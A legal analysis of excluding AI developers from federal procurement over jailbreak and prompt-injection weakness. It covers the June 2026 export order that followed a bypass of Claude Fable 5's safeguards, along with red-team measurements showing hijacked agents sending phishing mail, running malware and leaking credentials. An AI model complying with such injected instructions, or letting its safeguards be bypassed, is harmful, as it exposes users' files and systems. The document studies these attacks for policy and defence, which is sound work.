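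No FASCSA order against an American AI developer, including Anthropic, had come to light by early December 2026. In her preliminary ruling in March, Judge Lin found that the urgency in earlier section 3252 designations was missing for Anthropic, "a domestic company with a significant federal contracting business", according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation*. Her finding concerned due process and does not exempt American companies from either statute.

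### The closest analogy to a jailbreakable model

The products that each measure did not cover can help show what it rested on. A measure based only on exploitability should also have covered similar products from other suppliers, and one based only on control should have covered everything from the suspect supplier.

| Measure | Could agencies keep similar products from other suppliers? | Did any of the supplier's own products escape? |
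|---|---|---|
| Kaspersky directive, 2017 | Yes, other antivirus software | Yes, training and threat information, and code inside other companies' products |
| Kaspersky ban in statute, 2017 | Yes | No |
| Section 889, 2018 | Yes, other makers' network equipment | Yes, equipment that cannot route traffic or see user data |
| Acronis orders, 2025 and 2026 | Yes, other backup software | No published exemption for a type of product |
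| DeepSeek order, 2026 | Yes, other language models | No published exemption, but agencies can request exceptions |

In every case, agencies could keep using other suppliers' products of the same kind. For Kaspersky, Huawei, ZTE and DeepSeek, the publicly stated difference was a foreign adversary with some hold over the supplier. For Acronis, the difference is not public. So none of these measures is a clear example of the government excluding a supplier just because outsiders could exploit its product. (The June 2026 restriction on Claude Fable 5 did follow a jailbreak, but it was an export measure and not a purchasing one.)

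Kaspersky is still the closest analogy. If the benefits office's AI assistant could also run programs, it would have privileges like those of antivirus software, and an attacker who hijacked it could use them without the developer's help. Government lawyers would call this Tatel's stolen master key. They would add that foreign intelligence services are among the most likely attackers, so a jailbreak case does involve an adversary.

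But the adversary's position is different. Russia had legal power over Kaspersky, and could intercept its communications, in ways that it could not with a supplier that kept its staff and servers out of Russia. Replacing the software removed that advantage. A Russian agency that sends a malicious email to a federal office has no special power over the developer of the model that reads it, and it can send the same email after the office switches models. The analogy is stronger if one model is far easier to hijack than the others, because the attacker's advantage then depends on the choice of supplier.

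Another difference is that an agency can often restrict an AI assistant's access and still get most of the benefit. The benefits office, for example, could let the assistant read one case at a time and require a person to approve each outgoing message. An antivirus program is useless if it cannot inspect files, so in 2017 an agency could not have solved the problem by restricting what Kaspersky's software could read. The comparison with antivirus software is more convincing for a coding agent that must run programs to be useful.

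The Kaspersky affair may also help explain why Congress wrote "any person" into section 4713. Mayer Brown traces FASCSA to the 2017 directive, and Congress passed the act within weeks of the D.C. Circuit's decision. Officials had feared that Russia might act through Kaspersky or without its knowledge, and "any person" covers both without requiring them to prove which. If so, Congress wanted to avoid disputes over whether the supplier was complicit, rather than to make every hackable product a supply chain risk. This is only an inference, and the government can fairly reply that the text has no such limit.

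If Congress itself banned an American model by name because of jailbreaks, the Kaspersky decision would apply more directly. The developer would have a better argument than Kaspersky did, because Tatel wrote that courts take note when a law "seemingly burdens one among equals", and the developer could probably point to competing models with similar weaknesses. Its case would still be difficult, because Tatel also held that Congress may address the most urgent threat first and others later, and he regarded a ban on the government's own use as little more than a customer's decision to shop elsewhere.

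## The June 2026 export restriction prompted by a jailbreak

The federal action that comes closest to excluding a model for being jailbroken was an export restriction, not a purchasing ban. On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, without a license. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. The Commerce Department lifted the restriction on June 30.

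Anthropic had released the models on June 9. They share one underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5, the version for the general public, had safeguards meant to block dangerous cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work. The worry was that a jailbreak of Fable 5 might give any subscriber the abilities Anthropic was reserving for those partners.

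### How the order came about

The report of a bypass came from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic and one of its cloud providers. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon took its findings to the administration on the evening of June 11, and at least five other companies contacted officials that night or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). It is unclear whether the government had asked Amazon to test the model. Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks.

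Anthropic and the government disagree about what happened next. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on June 12 and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without further details. David Sacks, the administration's former AI czar, said that officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Nolan (2026) reports in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that senior officials described the order as a last resort after hours of talks.

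Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get a license before providing either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply.

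### What the government said and left unsaid

Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He did not explain what such users could do with the models or give specific details of the security concern. Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a jailbreak.

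Over the following weekend, Sacks publicly described the jailbreak as making a cyber weapon operable and accused Anthropic of putting a consumer product ahead of safety (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Other officials said they had acted against only one company because they considered no other model on the market as capable as Mythos. The government also reportedly suspected that a group linked to China had already used the bypass. The evidence for that is unknown, and Anthropic said the White House never raised Chinese access to Mythos with it.

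In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. When members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that was the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the department's AI testing body, according to S&P Global (2026). The government has not published an assessment showing that the bypass gave users anything dangerous.

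### Anthropic's reply

On the evening of the order, Anthropic called the bypass narrow. It said the demonstration it had reviewed found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a bypass. Testers from the US and British governments, private organizations and Anthropic had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before its release. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), none had found a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities.

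The company also suspected that no developer could currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, so it had tried to make jailbreaks narrow or hard to produce, and to detect the ones that succeeded. It said that recalling a model over one narrow bypass would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the same standard applied to every developer.

Anthropic's later tests supported most of this. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight that it tested on the exploit could write the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models. The exploit code still makes the episode look somewhat more serious than the company's first statement did, because writing an attack goes further than finding a flaw. Anthropic shared Amazon's report with Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who told Axios that the researchers had obtained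 the kind of ordinary help defenders need. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

These replies don't fully answer the government's concern, which was what Fable 5 could do if its safeguards failed more widely. A minor bypass might be an early sign of a worse one. On that view, it matters little that Haiku could do the same task, because Haiku has no Mythos-level abilities for a better jailbreak to unlock. But Anthropic's evidence was about the jailbreak Amazon had found, and the government's concern was a prediction about jailbreaks that nobody had found yet.

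### How the models came back

The government lifted the controls in two stages. On June 26, Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to more than 100 US institutions, including companies and government agencies, and to their foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) notes that his letter did not mention Fable 5. At the government's request, OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 that same day to a small group of partners.

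Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on June 30. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. He reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

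By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocked more harmless requests during routine coding. The company said that the government's testers had examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government's own experts thought well of the old safeguards that had prompted the order. It was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials to withdraw the controls, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

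### A license requirement imposed by letter

Export control law restricts what people may send abroad or share with foreigners. The Bureau of Industry and Security usually works through published rules, but it can also require a single company to get a license for certain transactions by sending it an "is informed" letter. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public comment. The bureau has often used these letters to stop sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to certain customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. A separate rule on "deemed exports" treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country.

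Lutnick cited two powers. One is section 4817 of Title 50, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers emerging technologies essential to national security. According to FindLaw's copy of the text, the department can impose temporary controls by telling a particular person to get a license, which supports the use of a letter. But the section applies only to technology that the government has identified through an interagency process that must include a period for public comment. Kessler testified that the order had no interagency review and did not need one. He may be right about the letter, but it is still unclear how a model released three days earlier had gone through the identification process, unless the government can rely on having identified some broader category of technology.

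The other power, which comes from a regulation on military intelligence, lets the bureau require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities gave the bureau a factual basis for seeing such a risk, but it found no precedent for using that risk to require a license for every foreign person in every country. The government could answer that a hostile intelligence service can open an account from anywhere, so a requirement limited to a few countries would be easy to evade.

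### Whether using a model is an export

A larger difficulty is that most customers never receive the model; they send text to Anthropic's servers and get text back. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau said that remote access to software in the cloud is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that the bureau lacks this power now. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since legislators sometimes pass bills to settle doubt about whether an agency already has a power.

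Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* discusses a possible defense of the restriction based on distillation, which means asking a model a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has warned that Chinese companies do this. If enough answers can reproduce a model's abilities, giving someone access to the model might amount to releasing the technology. The essay casts doubt on this argument because, under the export rules, giving a foreigner in the United States the machine-readable version of a program is not a deemed export, even though a skilled person can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

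Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government and calls its authority "plausible". He suggests that some of a model's answers could be controlled technology if they contain information necessary for developing or using items that the rules already cover, such as tools for cyberattacks. This argument works even though the model never leaves Anthropic's servers, because the answers do. But it doesn't fit the order well, since Lutnick restricted all use of the models by foreigners, including harmless uses such as a Canadian accountant checking a spreadsheet with Fable 5. To defend such a broad ban, the government would have to show that the safeguards could not reliably separate dangerous answers from harmless ones, which is what it and Anthropic disagreed about.

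No court ruled on whether the order was lawful. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada that had built its product on Fable 5, sued in federal court in Washington on June 23, arguing that the order exceeded the department's powers under the export statute and other laws. The company dropped the case after the controls ended, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), published by its law firm, Spencer Fane.

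The suit would have been difficult anyway. Most challenges to federal agencies rely on the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a judge set aside a decision that is arbitrary or poorly explained. Congress exempted export control decisions from the act's sections on rulemaking and judicial review, as the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* (2024) shows. A company can still argue that officials exceeded their statutory powers or violated the Constitution, but it generally cannot win by showing that they misjudged how serious a jailbreak was.

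### Comparison with an exclusion

An agency that tried to exclude Fable 5 under section 4713 because of the same bypass would have faced a different set of rules.

| | The export order | An exclusion under section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm addressed | Foreign military-intelligence users obtain the model's abilities | Someone manipulates a product that an agency buys |
| Findings | An unacceptable risk that the model will reach those users | A significant risk, a need to exclude, and no less intrusive measures reasonably available |
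| Notice | None in advance | Notice and 30 days to respond, unless the agency head finds an urgent national security need |
| Review | No ordinary review under the Administrative Procedure Act | A direct challenge in the D.C. Circuit |

The difference in harm matters most. Lutnick was trying to stop outsiders from misusing a public product, and no official is known to have said that the bypass endangered an agency's systems. When he lifted the controls, government agencies were among the first institutions to regain Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, while the public was still waiting for Fable 5. That order suggests that officials were worried about who was using the model rather than whether weak safeguards made it unsafe for agencies to run.

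Section 4713 requires the agency head to consider milder steps, which would help a developer. The two powers Lutnick cited, as commentators describe them, did not require him to do so. Anthropic's new filter, ready within 18 days, is good evidence that a milder step was available. The agency could reply that Anthropic made the fix only because the order forced it to. Whether that reply works would depend on the disputed conversations of June 12. If Amodei flatly refused to fix the problem, as Sacks said, a later agency could more easily claim that asking a developer for a fix is not a realistic alternative. It could not make that claim as easily if Anthropic had 90 minutes and no details.

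In practice, the two regimes differ less on notice and review than the table suggests. An agency head who invokes urgency can exclude a source first and hear from it afterwards, and the D.C. Circuit deferred heavily to the Defense Department in the Anthropic case. But an agency excluding a source still has to put its reasons in a record that judges will read, and Lutnick's brief letter would probably not have been enough.

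The government's use of export law is not evidence that section 4713 does not cover jailbreaks. Officials wanted to stop foreign users from accessing Fable 5, which an exclusion could not have done, and the Defense Department had already excluded Anthropic for other reasons. Officials did not restrict other models because those models were less capable, so they did not treat susceptibility to jailbreaks as enough by itself. For an exclusion, that kind of capability may matter much less than the access an agency has given the model to its files and email.

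## Measured differences between models and the case for singling one out

Testers have jailbroken every leading language model they have attacked persistently. An agency that excludes one developer because its model can be jailbroken therefore has to explain why it kept the others. Its best explanation would be a measurement showing that attacks succeed much more often against the excluded model than against its likely replacement. Government and independent testers have published such measurements, and some show large differences between models.

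### What an attack success rate measures

The usual measurement is the attack success rate, the share of test attacks that succeed against a model under stated conditions. Testers trying to hijack a benefits office's email assistant might attack the bare model, or the finished assistant with its filters and limited permissions. They might use attacks already available online, or spend a week developing new ones for this assistant. They might count every email as a separate attempt, or count the assistant as hijacked if any of fifty emails works. They might record a success when the assistant opens the wrong file, when it sends the file out, or only when it also hides this from the employee using it.

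The same assistant could score 2% under one set of these choices and 60% under another, so comparing two models' rates rarely makes sense unless the same testers attacked both in the same way.

An agency also needs to know which weakness the testers measured. If it vets its staff but not its incoming mail, a high success rate for prompt injection is usually a bigger worry than a high one for jailbreaks.

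### How small rates add up

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each attempt independently has the same chance *p* of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At an attack success rate of 1%, an attacker who sends 300 malicious emails has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. With 500 emails, the chance is over 99%.

The table shows the same calculation for three rates. The lowest and highest are the best and worst results from a late 2025 competition that compared 13 models.

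| Success rate per attempt | 20 attempts | 100 attempts | 300 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 10% | 39% | 78% | 99% |
| 1% | 18% | 63% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 8.5% | 83% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

The developer of the weakest model would cite the last column to argue that excluding one developer achieves little, because if an attacker can send a thousand emails unnoticed, the agency will almost certainly suffer a breach whichever model it picks. The government would respond with the column for 20 attempts. If the agency's security staff usually spot an attack and block the sender by then, switching from the worst model to the best cuts the chance of a breach from 83% to 10%.

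The agency should consider the chance of at least one leak if a single leak would be a disaster, as with a list of informants, and the number of leaks if each leaked file does separate damage. Over a thousand emails, the weakest model would leak about 85 times and the strongest about five.

Real attempts are not independent, though. An email that fails once may fail every time, and some tasks are harder to attack than others. When US government testers repeated their attacks multiple times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%, according to Weights & Biases, an AI software company. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have passed 80% on the second try. The formula is a useful warning that small success rates grow with repetition, but it probably overstates how quickly they grow.

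### What government testers have found

In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compared three DeepSeek models with four US models, three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely as the US frontier models to follow malicious instructions. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login credentials. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models.

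An agency could not judge the danger from a ratio such as "12 times" without knowing how often each model failed. A developer might also question the tester's neutrality, since Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick introduced the results as proof that "American AI dominates". But later independent work also found weak safeguards. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) examined a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for the research organization FAR.AI. Low-skill attackers got past its safeguards in 98% to 100% of cases in every area tested, and a public jailbreak made for the previous model still worked without changes.

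CAISI's later results make it harder to generalize about Chinese models. In July 2026 it tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai. The testers selected the most effective of 31 public hijacking attacks for each model and tried it in scenarios involving emails, calendar events and documents. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that none of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system to tailor new attacks to each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these for longer than the other open-weight models did, but not for as long as the closed American ones. This harder test covered only one task and one route of attack, so it is weaker evidence than the first test of how the models would perform across an agency's work.

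An agency could describe GLM-5.2 as fairly secure or badly safeguarded, depending on which results it quoted. The model refused most openly malicious requests about hacking, even when the testers used a public jailbreak. But it never refused during ten longer tasks that involved developing working exploits, and it answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, measures effort instead of a percentage, recording how long the institute's experts needed to find a universal jailbreak. That time rose roughly 40-fold, from minutes to several hours (UKTN, 2025). The institute still found some way around the safeguards of every system it tested, and the UK government noted that protection varied between companies.

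A jailbreak that takes several hours of expert work would stop a curious clerk, but a foreign intelligence service could easily do that work. Once someone has published a jailbreak, the next person may need only minutes. The pace of improvement is probably more useful to an agency weighing an exclusion than the number of hours, because it means last year's result may be weak evidence about this year's model.

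### What independent tests of prompt injection add

The largest public comparison of models' resistance to prompt injection is a competition run by the security company Gray Swan. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. An attack generally counted as successful only if the model took a harmful action and concealed it from the user. The attackers succeeded 8,648 times, and at least once against every model. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

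The ranking of the models seems to reflect real differences, because similar numbers of people attacked most of them and participants did not know which model was which. Some of the researchers worked for OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta, which had models in the competition, but none worked for Google. Google could fairly raise this if an agency relied on the results, though the anonymous design makes favoritism less likely.

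The percentages are harder to apply to an agency. Unlike a stranger emailing a federal office, the attackers could see the whole conversation and knew exactly what action they had to cause, but they had only one turn to succeed. Dziemian and colleagues warn against treating the rates as measures of security in real deployments.

An average can also hide big differences between tasks. Attackers beat Opus 4.5 in only 13 of 37 scenarios. If they had spread their roughly 12,000 attempts evenly, and each had the same 0.5% chance of success, they would have failed in about seven scenarios, not 24. So the model's safety probably varied a lot from task to task. Gemini's average was likewise raised considerably by scenarios in which the model operated a computer through its screen. Attacks succeeded 16.2% of the time there, against 8.9% when it used ordinary software tools. An agency that never lets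 a model control a screen would be wrong to rely on the 16.2% figure.

The results also suggest that an agency can't judge a model's security by its developer's nationality. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had a rate of 4.8%, much better than Gemini's. The most capable models didn't reliably do best either. The Claude and GPT families were clearly the most resistant. Dziemian and colleagues attribute the differences mostly to how each developer trains its models.

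After the competition, the researchers tried 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. Gemini 2.5 Pro had been the worst model in the competition, but 45% of these attacks worked on it, compared with 53% on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL and 51% on Amazon's Nova 1 Premier. Only 2.5% worked on Opus 4.5, which again had the lowest rate. Most models' rates were much higher than in the competition because the researchers used only attacks that had already worked on at least one model. An agency that wanted to exclude the worst model would have picked a different company after each test.

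In smaller tests, too, the ranking of models can depend on the attack used. In *AgentCanary* (2026), a security evaluation for AI agents, Z.ai's GLM-5 had a better overall score than Claude Sonnet 4.5 against one set of injected instructions (82.9 to 78.1) but a worse score against another (69.8 to 74.6).

*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (November 2026), a study of injections that corrupt AI-written compliance documents, found a far wider gap, with average success rates from 10.7% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 89.7% for Qwen2.5-7B. But all three models with rates above 80% were small, older open-weight models, so the gap is little help in choosing between two current flagship products. Against Claude, four kinds of attack succeeded no more than 5% of the time, so at least one other kind must have worked far more often to produce the 10.7% average.

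All these figures go out of date quickly. Gray Swan reran its competition several times up to August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI developer Reflection. By then, some of the models in the original comparison had newer versions.

### Whether a shared flaw can justify excluding one developer

A court reviewing an exclusion would ask, among other things, whether it was "arbitrary and capricious". The Northern District of California explained that an agency fails this test if it relies on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider, ignores an important part of the problem, gives an explanation that contradicts the evidence, or reaches a conclusion too implausible to be a product of expert judgment. The test is deferential, so the judge would not ask whether excluding the developer was the best decision.

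The developer would argue that a trait every model shares cannot explain why the agency treated one differently. In *Transactive Corp. v. United States* (1996), the D.C. Circuit described a line of precedent under which an agency acts arbitrarily if it gives insufficient reasons for treating similar situations differently. The developer would add that CAISI, the government's own tester, contributed to research in which attackers succeeded against all 13 models. If the agency writes in its memorandum only that the excluded model "is vulnerable to prompt injection", that is also true of the replacement. The government's "black box" concession in the Anthropic litigation further weakens the agency's position.

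The government would answer that models share the flaw to very different degrees. All cars take time to stop, but a fleet manager can still reject the one with the longest braking distance. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* noted that the models "differed sharply" and that such comparisons can help users understand the risks of the models they might adopt. A 12-fold difference in hijacking, or 94% compliance against 8%, is a reason to exclude one developer that doesn't apply to its competitors.

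The government can also argue that it may deal with the worst model first. In *Personal Watercraft Industry Association v. Department of Commerce* (1995), the D.C. Circuit let the government restrict jet skis in a California marine sanctuary without also restricting other kinds of boat. An agency does not have to solve every part of a problem before it can solve any part. On this view, an agency should not have to keep the model that is easiest to hijack until it is ready to remove the others.

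That precedent gives the government only limited support, because the jet ski rule applied to a whole class of craft, whoever made them, while excluding one AI developer is closer to banning a single brand. An agency that says it is starting with the worst model must also have determined which model is worst. If it tested only the developer it excluded, it has no basis for the claim and could easily be wrong, given how unstable the rankings were in the competition.

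The developer is right that other models can be jailbroken too, and the government is right that attacks succeed more often on some models than on others. If the agency's stated reason for excluding a model would also exclude its replacement, the reason doesn't explain the choice. "Attackers can hijack this model" would exclude both. The agency could explain the choice by showing, for example, that attackers hijacked the model in 30% of tests in its email system and the alternative in 2%. That would answer the charge of arbitrariness on this point, but it would not settle whether jailbreak susceptibility is a supply chain risk at all.

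The D.C. Circuit might not require a published comparison of attack success rates. It had none before it when it rejected Anthropic's claim that the company's exclusion was arbitrary. But the Defense Department was relying on Anthropic's own restrictions, which were specific to that company. An agency relying on the risk of hijacking would have to compare models before it had a reason to single one out.

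An agency might instead rely on an incident in its own systems. If a malicious email tricked its assistant into leaking files, the incident would show that the danger was real, but not that another model would have resisted the email. The agency could find out by trying the same attack on the replacement in a safe environment. The competition results suggest that the answer would depend on which model had failed. Attacks that beat Qwen3 VL never worked on Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, while attacks that beat Opus 4.5 worked on the others between 44% and 81% of the time. Replacing a strong model after a breach could therefore easily make the agency more vulnerable.

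### What a defensible threshold would need

An agency could reduce the risk of an arbitrary decision by setting a threshold in advance, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks in a certain use. If it waits until it sees the scores, it can set the threshold just below the score of a company it dislikes. No statute sets such a threshold, and a single one would not suit every use. A rate that is tolerable in an assistant that suggests meeting times could be intolerable in one that can send case files to the public.

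The agency should test the configuration it uses or plans to use. CAISI tested the closed American models with the safeguards that ordinary customers get, but it ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers without extra safeguards, as an organization hosting the model itself might. CAISI cautions that the same model could score differently through a company's online service. The comparison was reasonable for a general report, but it would be a poor basis for excluding a contractor that runs GLM-5.2 behind a good filter, or for trusting a government version of Claude that lacks the public version's filters. The benefits office should test its own assistant with the mailbox, permissions and approval steps that its staff would use.

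A threshold also has to account for the replacement model. An absolute limit alone might exclude every model or none, and a ratio alone can make a trivial difference look serious, since a model that fails once in 10,000 attempts fails ten times as often as one that fails once in 100,000. The agency would do better to require both a level of risk that matters for the intended use and a clear gap between the two models. The same testers should attack both models with equal effort and develop attacks specifically for each. Otherwise, the replacement may look safer only because testers put less effort into breaking it.

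The test also has to be large enough. If attackers succeed 6 times in 100 against one model and once in 100 against another, two equally secure models would still produce a gap at least that large about one time in eight. If the same rates hold over 1,000 attempts per model, chance is no longer a plausible explanation, provided the attempts are reasonably varied, because a thousand copies of one email would mostly measure how the models react to that email.

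Updates are the hardest part of the case for singling out one model. Judge Katsas said at the D.C. Circuit's May hearing that "AI three months from now will be totally different from the AI of today", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). He was questioning Anthropic about its control over future versions, but the remark also suggests that security test results should expire. Newer versions can be much more resistant to attack. In the rerun of the competition's attacks, 16% succeeded against Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

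Retesting with the old attacks is not enough, because a developer may have fixed only those. NIST reported that Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet was much more resistant to attacks from earlier tests, but the success rate rose sharply when US testers developed new attacks for it. Some updates hardly help at all. The old jailbreak still worked on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example.

A section 4713 exclusion covers the whole company, so an agency that excluded Google over Gemini 2.5 Pro would also lose access to Gemini 3 Pro, which might have been the easiest replacement to install. To keep its decision in line with its evidence, the agency could promise to test each major new version the developer submits and lift the exclusion if one meets the threshold.

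## Required findings, notice and less severe measures

Even if an agency has measured a real gap between two models, it can't immediately exclude the weaker model's developer. Section 4713 requires several steps first, and the hardest in a jailbreak case is a written finding that no less severe measure would be enough. The Defense Department had to make that finding about Anthropic under both statutes. Judge Lin and the D.C. Circuit reviewed its attempts within a month of each other and reached opposite results.

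### The steps in order

First, the agency's chief acquisition officer and chief information officer must jointly recommend the exclusion on the ground that a covered procurement carries a significant supply chain risk. In a jailbreak case, the test results should enter the record at this step.

The agency then notifies the source and must disclose the basis for the recommendation as far as national security and law enforcement allow. The source has 30 days to reply with information and arguments.

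After considering the reply, the agency head must determine in writing that exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available", a phrase the D.C. Circuit quotes. The determination must also specify its scope. An agency head could therefore exclude a developer only from purchases in which the model will read mail from outside, while other offices keep using the same model to draft speeches.

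The agency must also notify Congress and explain which less intrusive measures officials considered and why those were not reasonably available. The agency head must then review the determination every year. Annual review suits AI models because new versions released during the year may make the original test results useless.

If the agency head determines that "an urgent national security interest requires the immediate exercise of the authority", the agency can exclude the source first, then notify it "as soon as practicable" and let it reply. The agency head must still make the written findings.

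The other two powers work differently:

| Step | Section 4713 | Section 3252 | FASCSA order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | The agency's acquisition and information chiefs | The secretary consults relevant officials; the department's rules add a joint recommendation and an intelligence risk assessment | The interagency council |
| Notice to the source before the decision | Yes, with 30 days to reply, unless the matter is urgent | The statute requires none | Yes, with 30 days to reply |
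| Less intrusive measures | The agency head makes a written finding | The secretary makes a written finding | The council discusses them in its recommendation |
| Congress | Receives notice, including a discussion of alternatives | Receives notice, including a discussion of alternatives | Receives notice of the order |

Lin suggested that section 3252 has this gap because Congress was presumably thinking of hostile foreign actors, most of whom have no due process rights in the United States. An American AI developer does have those rights, and she held that the department can violate the Constitution even if it follows the statute.

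### Two courts on the search for alternatives

The department's written findings about Anthropic included the required sentence on less intrusive measures. The Northern District of California called such statements "boilerplate", because nothing in the record discussed any particular measure. Defense Secretary Hegseth sent six identical notices to congressional committees, and none contained the required discussion. Emil Michael, the under secretary who wrote the risk memorandum, later declared that the department had considered less restrictive means, but did not elaborate. Lin inferred that Hegseth had stated the conclusion without doing the reasoning.

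She also found that the wrong official had assessed the risk. The department's rules give that job to the Under Secretary of Defense for Intelligence, but Michael did it while he was negotiating the contract with Anthropic. He said that reorganizations in 2025 had made his office responsible for supply chain assessments of AI, but not that the department had changed the rule or that the intelligence official was unavailable. The error matters because an intelligence official has less of a stake in the deal. Section 4713 has no equivalent safeguard, because a civilian agency can proceed without a risk assessment if the interagency council has not shared one.

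The government argued that these errors were harmless. Lin replied that a complete failure to follow a required procedure isn't harmless "if there is any uncertainty at all" about its effect, quoting an older D.C. Circuit decision. Hegseth might have changed his mind if he had known more, and Congress might have asked questions.

The D.C. Circuit majority was far more forgiving when it reviewed the section 4713 exclusion. It accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" without "a granular inquiry into every possible use of Claude", according to the opinion as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026). Axios reported that the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, had told the judges that the department needed to act quickly.

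As a general rule, this holding would nearly eliminate the requirement. Studying alternatives always takes time and money, and Congress told agencies to study them anyway. The holding is easier to defend as a judgment about one risk. The department feared what Anthropic would train into future versions of Claude, and an audit of how each contractor was using the current version would not have resolved that concern.

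Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, told the D.C. Circuit that if Claude didn't meet the government's needs, the government could "just not buy it", in Bloomberg Government's paraphrase. According to Courthouse News, Dunbar contrasted ordinary decisions about buying new models with "a never-before-used blacklisting authority". Lin largely agreed that the department could have used its normal purchasing powers to remove Claude, and Anthropic had offered to help.

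The department's best reply was that declining to buy from Anthropic would not stop a main contractor from using it as a subcontractor. Lin answered that Michael had not mentioned this problem in his memorandum, and that ordinary purchasing rules already deal with risky subcontractors. Her first answer is strong because courts judge an agency by the reasons it gave at the time. Her second is weaker because the rule she cited as an example covers only subcontracts above $45,000 with companies that the government has debarred, suspended or proposed to debar. The government needs separate grounds to debar a company, and the rule exempts off-the-shelf items, which might include a standard license for an AI model.

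Lawfare, a national security law site, gives a better example. The department can tell main contractors on specific contracts not to use Anthropic as a subcontractor. That would have worked, but officials would first have had to find the relevant contracts. Whether this measure was "reasonably available" depends on how much of that work a court expects officials to do, and the two courts expected different amounts.

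### Notice, urgency and the Hesai decision

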